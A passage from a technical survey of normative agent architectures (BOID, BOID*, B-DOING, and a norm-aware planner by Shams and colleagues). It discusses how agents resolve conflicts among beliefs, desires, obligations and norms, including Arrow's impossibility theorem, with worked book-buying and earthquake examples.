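Governatori and Rotolo (2008), in *BIO Logical Agents*, follow BOID but express the agent types in defeasible logic, which handles ties differently. BOID creates an extension for each way of settling a tie and then has to select one. Defeasible logic is sceptical, so when two rules conflict and neither has priority, it draws neither conclusion. The friend who ranks his obligation and his intention equally would therefore conclude neither that he should pay the debt nor that he should attend the conference. This avoids having to select an extension, but an agent that has to act still needs a way to break the tie.

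Governatori and Rotolo also define a social agent more strictly. They require obligations to prevail over intentions, so a BIOD agent, which counts as social in the original architecture, would not qualify. They argue that social agents in this sense either require more complex computation or have philosophical drawbacks. Basic defeasible logic requires less computation, because a program can compute everything that follows from a set of rules in time proportional to the size of the set. Their result suggests that changing an agent from stable to social, which looks like a matter of reordering letters in the original BOID, can require more computation or introduce those philosophical drawbacks.

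### BOID* and reasoning back from a purpose

Realism has a gap that BOID's feedback loop creates. Suppose an agent wants decaf coffee and believes that it can have decaf only if decaf is available. In BOID this becomes:

- Desire: always → have decaf
- Belief: have decaf → decaf is available

No belief rule applies at first, so the agent applies the desire. The feedback loop then triggers the belief rule, and the agent concludes without evidence that decaf is available. Putting beliefs first does not prevent this, because the desire creates a belief rather than overriding one. The extension also passes a test of realism from the 2005 paper. The test requires, roughly, that any belief rules the agent would apply without its desires still apply when the desires are present, and here the agent would apply none without them.

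The example comes from Thomason. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) use it in *BOID* to motivate a revised architecture, BOID*. They argue that BOID uses the same kind of rule for an action's results and its preconditions, so the feedback loop treats the availability of decaf as a result of having it rather than a precondition.

BOID* therefore has two kinds of rules. A default rule runs forward and has the form "if a, then b", while an abductive rule runs backward and has the form "to achieve a, b is needed". Abduction is inference from a result to something that would explain it or bring it about. For example, if you know that birds fly and see an animal flying, you might infer by abduction that it is a bird. Pandžić and colleagues admit that such a conclusion can be little more than a guess. In BOID*, rules for beliefs and intentions can be of either kind, but rules for obligations and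 desires run only backward, from a purpose to what it requires.

Their main example is an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and sees a drowning child on the way. The original BOID would have two obligation rules, "promise → meet" and "drowning child → help", and the designer would give the second a higher priority without recording why. BOID* reaches the decision in stages:

1. **Goal generation.** The agent applies only its forward belief and intention rules. It already has the intention "promise → meet", so its current goal is to meet the friend.
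2. **Deliberation.** It reasons backward from its purposes. To save a life it ought to help the child, and it can help only if there is a child drowning. To avoid breaking its promises it ought to meet the friend, and this requires that it made a promise.
3. **Selection.** It discards any chain that depends on a condition it firmly believes to be false, and compares the rest by priority. Saving a life outranks keeping promises.
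4. **Intention revision.** It adds the intention "drowning child → help" and lowers the priority of the intention to meet the friend.
5. **Goal generation again.** It uses the revised intentions to produce its new goal.

The designer still supplies the ranking, but it now applies to purposes. The same ranking would therefore cover a burning house or a traffic accident without needing a new priority for each.

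For the decaf drinker, deliberation produces the intention "decaf is available → have decaf". The intention has no effect until the agent has evidence that decaf is available. If it firmly believes there is none, it forms the intention not to have decaf. Either way, its desire no longer produces a belief about what the café stocks.

The published definitions need some repair before an agent could use them. In deliberation a higher number means a higher priority, but in goal generation the rule with the lowest number goes first. When the agent overrides the intention to meet its friend, it sets that intention's number to 0. Under a literal reading, this puts the intention first in step 5 (unless other numbers are negative), so the agent still goes to lunch. The definitions also don't assign a number to the new intention to help.

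The comparison in step 3 causes a further problem because it covers all of an agent's purposes, even those that don't conflict. Suppose an agent ranks obligations above desires, has a standing obligation to save lives and wants dinner. Unless it firmly believes that nobody is drowning, the chain for saving lives remains available and outranks the chain for dinner, so the agent would never plan dinner. Comparing only purposes that conflict would solve this. Pandžić and colleagues work through their examples by hand and report no implementation, so they had no occasion to run into either problem.

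BOID* adds one kind of anticipation, in which the agent starts from a future state that it wants or ought to bring about and works out what that state requires. It doesn't work out what else an action would cause. For example, when deliberating about going to the dentist, the agent checks the conditions for going but does not apply the forward belief that the visit will hurt until the next round of goal generation, after it has formed the intention to go.

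The chain that leads to Chris's task contains that task and its requirements, but not Al's duty to tell Bob. A designer could add "keep Bob informed" as a separate purpose, but it would have its own chain, and Al would still choose between the tasks without considering what it would owe Bob afterwards. Obligations take no part in goal generation either, so Al could not discover the duty there. With the original BOID, Al would have found the duty before choosing, unless it already knew that Bob was out of reach.

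## Weighing desires, obligations and norms against each other

In BOID, the designer settles conflicts by ranking rules, or whole components, before the agent knows what is at stake. In 2002, Dignum and colleagues proposed B-DOING, named after its beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. A B-DOING agent instead ranks the situations it could bring about separately by its desires, its obligations and its norms, then combines the three rankings to derive its goals.

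### Three rankings

The agent first weighs its desires, obligations and norms against each other to choose a set of goals, then forms intentions for the goals it commits to. Its desires may conflict or be impossible to satisfy, but it must be able to achieve all its goals together. It also considers its existing goals, and if it is strongly committed to them, it replaces them only with something much better.

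The rankings cover possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things could turn out. For desires, one world ranks above another if it satisfies every desire that the other satisfies and at least one more. The designer decides how to rank the remaining pairs.

For obligations, the ranking depends on penalties. Let PW(w, a, b, x) be the cost of the punishment that agent a faces in world w for failing in its obligations to b, where society x enforces the penalty. As far as a's obligations to b are concerned,

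w is at least as good as w′ when PW(w, a, b, x) ≤ PW(w′, a, b, x)

For norms, the agent ranks worlds by their social worth, from highest to lowest. In both cases, the two conditions of prohairetic deontic logic described earlier determine what the agent ought to do, given the ranking.

Social worth includes more than material benefit. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a school working bee, where parents volunteer to do jobs for the school. The work benefits the school's members, and doing it together brings the community closer than a gift of money would. They conclude that a norm amounts to a claim that these benefits outweigh the burden on the individual. But if the norm already accounts for that burden, an agent that weighs the norm against its own desires may count the burden twice.

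### The book-buying example

A user asks a software agent to buy a book as cheaply as possible. The agent finds it at Amazon for $40, bids $35 for a copy on eBay, and promises to buy through a broker called El Cheapo if the broker can find one for under $30. The user then says the book must arrive by Monday, so the agent orders it from Amazon. Immediately afterwards, the eBay bid wins, and El Cheapo reports a copy for $28 before the agent can cancel the request.

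The agent now owes money to three sellers for one book. Its budget is $50, and even the two cheapest copies would cost $63 together, so it can pay only one seller. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10.

| Seller paid | Price | Amazon's fee | Total | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | None | $40 | Damaged public reputation at eBay, some trouble with El Cheapo |
| eBay | $35 | $10 | $45 | Some trouble with El Cheapo |
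| El Cheapo | $28 | $10 | $38 | Damaged public reputation at eBay |

The agent's desire to spend as little as possible favours El Cheapo, though only by $2. Its obligations favour Amazon, because Dignum and colleagues judge the penalty for cancelling there the most severe. Its norms favour eBay. They require it to keep public commitments first when it can't keep them all, because losing a public reputation does the most social harm.

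The formal definitions don't quite produce these results. PW measures the penalty for failing one party, so the agent has a separate ranking for each seller, and each ranking puts paying that seller first. To conclude that its obligations as a whole favour Amazon, the agent must already have decided that a $10 fee is worse than a damaged reputation at eBay. The formulas for the norms likewise require the agent to adopt the goal of meeting each obligation, without putting eBay first.

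The analysis also drops the Monday deadline, although that was the reason for ordering from Amazon. If Amazon alone could deliver in time and the agent's desires included on-time delivery, its desires and obligations might both favour Amazon.

### Fixed priority and majority rule

The simplest way to combine the rankings is to always give one of them priority. Dignum and colleagues call an agent dutiful if it puts its obligations first, social if it puts its norms first, and hedonistic if it puts its desires first. The dutiful agent pays Amazon, the social agent pays eBay, and the hedonistic agent pays El Cheapo.

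An agent that follows a fixed priority doesn't consider how much it could gain or lose. If Amazon charged $49, the dutiful agent would still pay that to avoid the $10 fee, even though cancelling and buying from El Cheapo would cost $11 less in total.

They propose two heuristics as a more flexible alternative. Under the first, the agent follows its desires if no norm or obligation applies, or if those that apply favour the same option. Under the second, it chooses the option favoured by at least two of the three sources. They defend each possible majority separately:

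- If desires and obligations agree, the agent chose to take on the obligations, so it apparently considers them more important than the norms.
- If desires and norms agree, breaking the obligation mainly affects the party to whom the agent owes it.
- If obligations and norms agree, an agent that followed its desires could expect sanctions, which might hamper its own goals later.

They say that the second of these arguments would lead the agent to pay eBay, but two paragraphs later they correctly say that the majority rule does not work in the example, because each source prefers a different seller. Desires and norms would agree on eBay only if El Cheapo were not an option and Amazon waived its fee, so that eBay cost $35 against Amazon's $40. They suggest that when the rule fails, the agent could fall back on a fixed order, such as obligations, then norms, then desires. With that order, it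 would pay Amazon.

The rule can also fail with only two options. Suppose the house robot must choose between delivering a beer and recharging. If its obligation favours the beer, its desire favours recharging and no norm applies, neither option has the support of two sources.

A more thorough vote would compare the sellers in pairs, using the full rankings instead of only the first choices. The desires rank the sellers by total cost, with El Cheapo first, Amazon second and eBay third. The obligations put Amazon first and presumably eBay second, because paying eBay avoids the public damage and leaves only some trouble with El Cheapo. The norms put eBay first, but the example does not specify which seller comes second.

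If the norms rank Amazon second, Amazon beats each of the other sellers by two sources to one. If they rank El Cheapo second, then Amazon beats eBay, eBay beats El Cheapo and El Cheapo beats Amazon, each by two to one. The agent then has no best option, because whichever seller it picks, two of the three sources rank another one higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses the same pattern of three rankings to explain the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century.

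### The impossibility result

Dignum and colleagues explain the lack of a good general method by a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting. Doyle and Wellman (1991), in *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories*, adapted it to a single reasoner with several criteria. In their version, a method for combining rankings should meet five conditions:

- **Collective rationality.** The method produces a combined ranking, without cycles, from any set of separate rankings.
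- **Pareto principle.** If at least one ranking puts one option above another and none puts them the other way round, the combined ranking agrees.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The combined order of two options depends only on how the separate rankings order those two.
- **Nondictatorship.** No single ranking always determines the combined one.
- **Conflict resolution.** If any ranking compares two options, the combined one does too.

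When there are more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails the first because it can produce a cycle.

Dignum and colleagues weaken the third condition. They say that only the separate rankings may influence the combined one, which mostly repeats the first condition. The real condition is stricter. For example, whether the agent ranks eBay above El Cheapo must not depend on where its norms place Amazon.

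Fixed priority meets every condition except nondictatorship. Doyle and Wellman show that any method meeting the first three conditions uses fixed priority wherever it resolves conflicts, consulting a lower criterion only where those above it are indifferent. They consider this too rigid. Lower criteria can't override a higher one even if they all oppose it, and no fixed priority can reproduce a majority vote among three criteria on two options.

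An agent buying a book needs only a first choice, not a complete ranking, but this does not help much. Doyle and Wellman cite Amartya Sen's observation that proofs of such results typically also apply to methods that select only the best options.

### Does it apply to one agent's criteria?

Arrow's theorem is about combining the preferences of different people, and philosophers disagree about whether it also applies to one person's criteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth May argued in 1954 that it does, and that we should expect people to have cyclical preferences when their criteria conflict. Susan Hurley argued that it does not apply to moral values, because a moral criterion can rank a set of options in only one way, whereas a person can change their mind about them. On her view, a method for weighing moral reasons doesn't need to meet the first condition,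 which requires it to handle every possible set of rankings.

Hurley's argument is less convincing for a B-DOING agent. The agent owed eBay nothing before the auction ended, and a few minutes later it was obliged to pay $35. The user's wishes changed during the same afternoon. A designer therefore has to provide a method before knowing what rankings the agent will have, which is the situation Arrow described. The designer of a very narrow agent may know enough about its possible obligations to rule out the troublesome combinations, and could then use a method that would fail elsewhere. Even a fixed set of rankings may not avoid the problem, since, according to the encyclopedia, related impossibility results can sometimes apply to a single set.

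The theorem also assumes that the agent knows only the order of the options. B-DOING's definitions assign each world a penalty and a social worth, but use these values only to rank the worlds. The agent therefore discards how large the values are, which could help it resolve the conflict.

### A common scale

An agent that keeps this information can express desires, obligations and norms on one scale and add them up. Doyle and Wellman point out that it needs comparisons both within each criterion and between criteria. To choose between El Cheapo and Amazon, for example, the agent must know that El Cheapo is $2 cheaper and how $2 compares with a loss of reputation.

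In the book example, let R be the amount the agent would pay to avoid the damage at eBay and H the amount it would pay to avoid the trouble with El Cheapo. Neither value is in the original example. The full costs are then:

- Amazon: 40 + R + H
- eBay: 45 + H
- El Cheapo: 38 + R

Amazon always costs 2 + H more than El Cheapo, so it is never the best choice unless the deadline counts. The obligations favour Amazon only because the ranking by penalties counts the $10 cancellation fee but not the $12 that the agent saves on the price. Paying eBay is best if R is greater than 7 + H. If Amazon waived the fee, eBay and El Cheapo would both become $10 cheaper, so the choice between them would not change.

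Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that a common scale can represent degrees of preference, but object that the weights are static. They want the weights to depend on the situation. For example, gaining $10 matters less to someone with a higher income, and an obligation matters more if it is to someone the agent knows and likes.

This is a good objection to constant weights, but values on a common scale can depend on the situation. For example, if the value of money is the natural logarithm of the agent's wealth, a gain of $10 is worth 0.095 to an agent with $100 and 0.010 to one with $1,000. Reputation can vary in the same way. Suppose H is $2 and R is $1 for every future purchase the agent expects to make on eBay. With 5 expected purchases, El Cheapo costs $43 and eBay $47, so the agent pays El Cheapo. With 20, the same formula gives $58 for El Cheapo and $47 for eBay, so the agent pays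 eBay. B-DOING's ranking of desires already depends on the agent's current state, and there is no obvious reason why utilities could not do so too.

The majority rule, offered as a more flexible alternative, is less sensitive to circumstances because it responds to a change only if the change alters a source's first choice.

Obtaining the numbers is the harder problem. Doyle and Wellman expected designers to resist numerical utilities because such utilities are excessively precise and intolerably burdensome to specify. They suggested that a program might learn useful values from experience.

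Grades require less precision. In a method described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each voter grades every option, and the option with the highest median grade wins. Suppose the grades from desires, obligations and norms, in that order, are good, good and poor for Amazon; acceptable, acceptable and excellent for eBay; and excellent, poor and acceptable for El Cheapo. The rankings form the cycle described earlier, but Amazon wins because its median grade is good and the others' are only acceptable. The method works only if "good" means roughly the same for all three sources. If their standards can differ widely, a result similar to Arrow's applies again. Any fault in the grades also affects the outcome, and here the method selects Amazon, which the full costs rule out.

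### Comparing consequences

The last method Dignum and colleagues consider is to work out what each choice would lead to and compare the resulting states. For example, if the agent pays only El Cheapo, it pays a fine to Amazon, gains a bad reputation at eBay and spends the minimum. This is better than voting by source because the price and the fee belong to the same outcome, so the agent can add them together.

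However, they say only that the agent should compare the "scores" of the states, without explaining how to calculate them. Scoring a state that combines a fine, a bad reputation and a low price requires a common scale, so the method depends on the approach they had criticised. The agent must also predict the relevant consequences. Their simplified formula leaves out some consequences of breaking the norms.

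In the end, the agent in the example doesn't have to weigh anything, because two of the three obligations disappear, one through negotiation and the other through luck. It persuades Amazon to waive the fee. It offers to pay eBay, but then discovers that the seller had misdescribed the book, so it can cancel the bid. It buys from El Cheapo for $28 and satisfies all its norms, obligations and desires. The methods for combining rankings would not have produced this result, since they all take the obligations as given.

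The ending suggests a practical improvement, which is that the agent could consider asking to be released from an obligation as one of its possible actions. Asking often takes little effort. If Amazon waives the fee half the time, asking saves an agent that intends to buy elsewhere an average of $5.

### Scoring whole plans

A B-DOING agent chooses its goals before it works out how to achieve them, and may have to abandon a goal if it finds no way to achieve it. The planner by Shams and colleagues chooses goals and the actions to achieve them at the same time. It generates complete plans, including ones that break norms, and scores each by the value of its goals minus the penalties for its violations.

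Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic also adds up weighted violations, but it has no separate term for goals.

In the full earthquake scenario, the agent can run a hospital, worth 25, as well as the survivors' camp, worth 18. The penalty of 5 applies to building a shelter within 3 time units of detecting a shock. A second norm requires the agent to stop water distribution within 2 time units of detecting poison, with a penalty of 10. The researchers compare three plans:

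| Goals achieved | Norms violated | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | None | 25 |
| Hospital and camp | The ban on building, twice | 25 + 18 − 5 − 5 = 33 |
| Hospital and camp | None | 25 + 18 = 43 |

The agent would rather break the ban twice than give up the camp, but it chooses the third plan, which achieves both goals without a violation. If the agent had compared only the camp with the ban, it might have treated them as incompatible. Shams and colleagues don't define conflicts in advance, because goals that clash at one moment may be achievable at different times in the same plan.

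The third plan's 10-point advantage over the second is less reassuring than it seems, because it comes from the agent not checking for shocks again shortly before building. Before it can build, the agent has to detect a shock, evacuate the area for 5 time units and secure it for 3. By then, the ban that followed the first detection has expired, so the agent can violate the norm only if it makes that second check.

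This happens because the program treats detecting a shock or detecting poison as an action the agent may choose, and the related norm applies only after the agent has taken that action. A plan in which the agent never tests the water therefore incurs no penalty for continuing to distribute it. A designer could prevent this by treating shocks and poison as events outside the agent's control, or by adding an obligation to check for them.

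The published definitions also differ from the program. In the definitions, the agent can build only if it has not detected a shock, and it can evacuate only after detecting one. None of its actions undoes a detection, so the camp would be impossible. The program omits the condition on building, and the scores of 33 and 43 depend on that omission.

The formula has no term for the cost of an action, which matters in the book example. If getting the book is a single goal with a fixed value, the agent ignores the three prices and compares only the penalties. It would pay Amazon if the damage at eBay were worth less than $10, even though El Cheapo is cheaper overall. The designer would have to include the price, either as a separate cost or in the value of the goal.

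Because the penalties are constants, the objection to static weights applies here too. The formula also doesn't distinguish obligations from norms in the sense used by Dignum and colleagues. B-DOING ranks worlds by punishment for obligations but by social worth for norms, whereas the formula would count harm to society only if the designer entered it as a penalty.

Shams and colleagues prove that the program finds exactly the plans their model allows and chooses one with the highest utility. They describe the implementation as a proof of concept for a single agent and leave replanning after an interruption to future work. The plan is guaranteed to be the best only for the numbers the designer supplied, and the scenario does not test whether 5 and 10 are reasonable penalties for building too early and distributing poisoned water.
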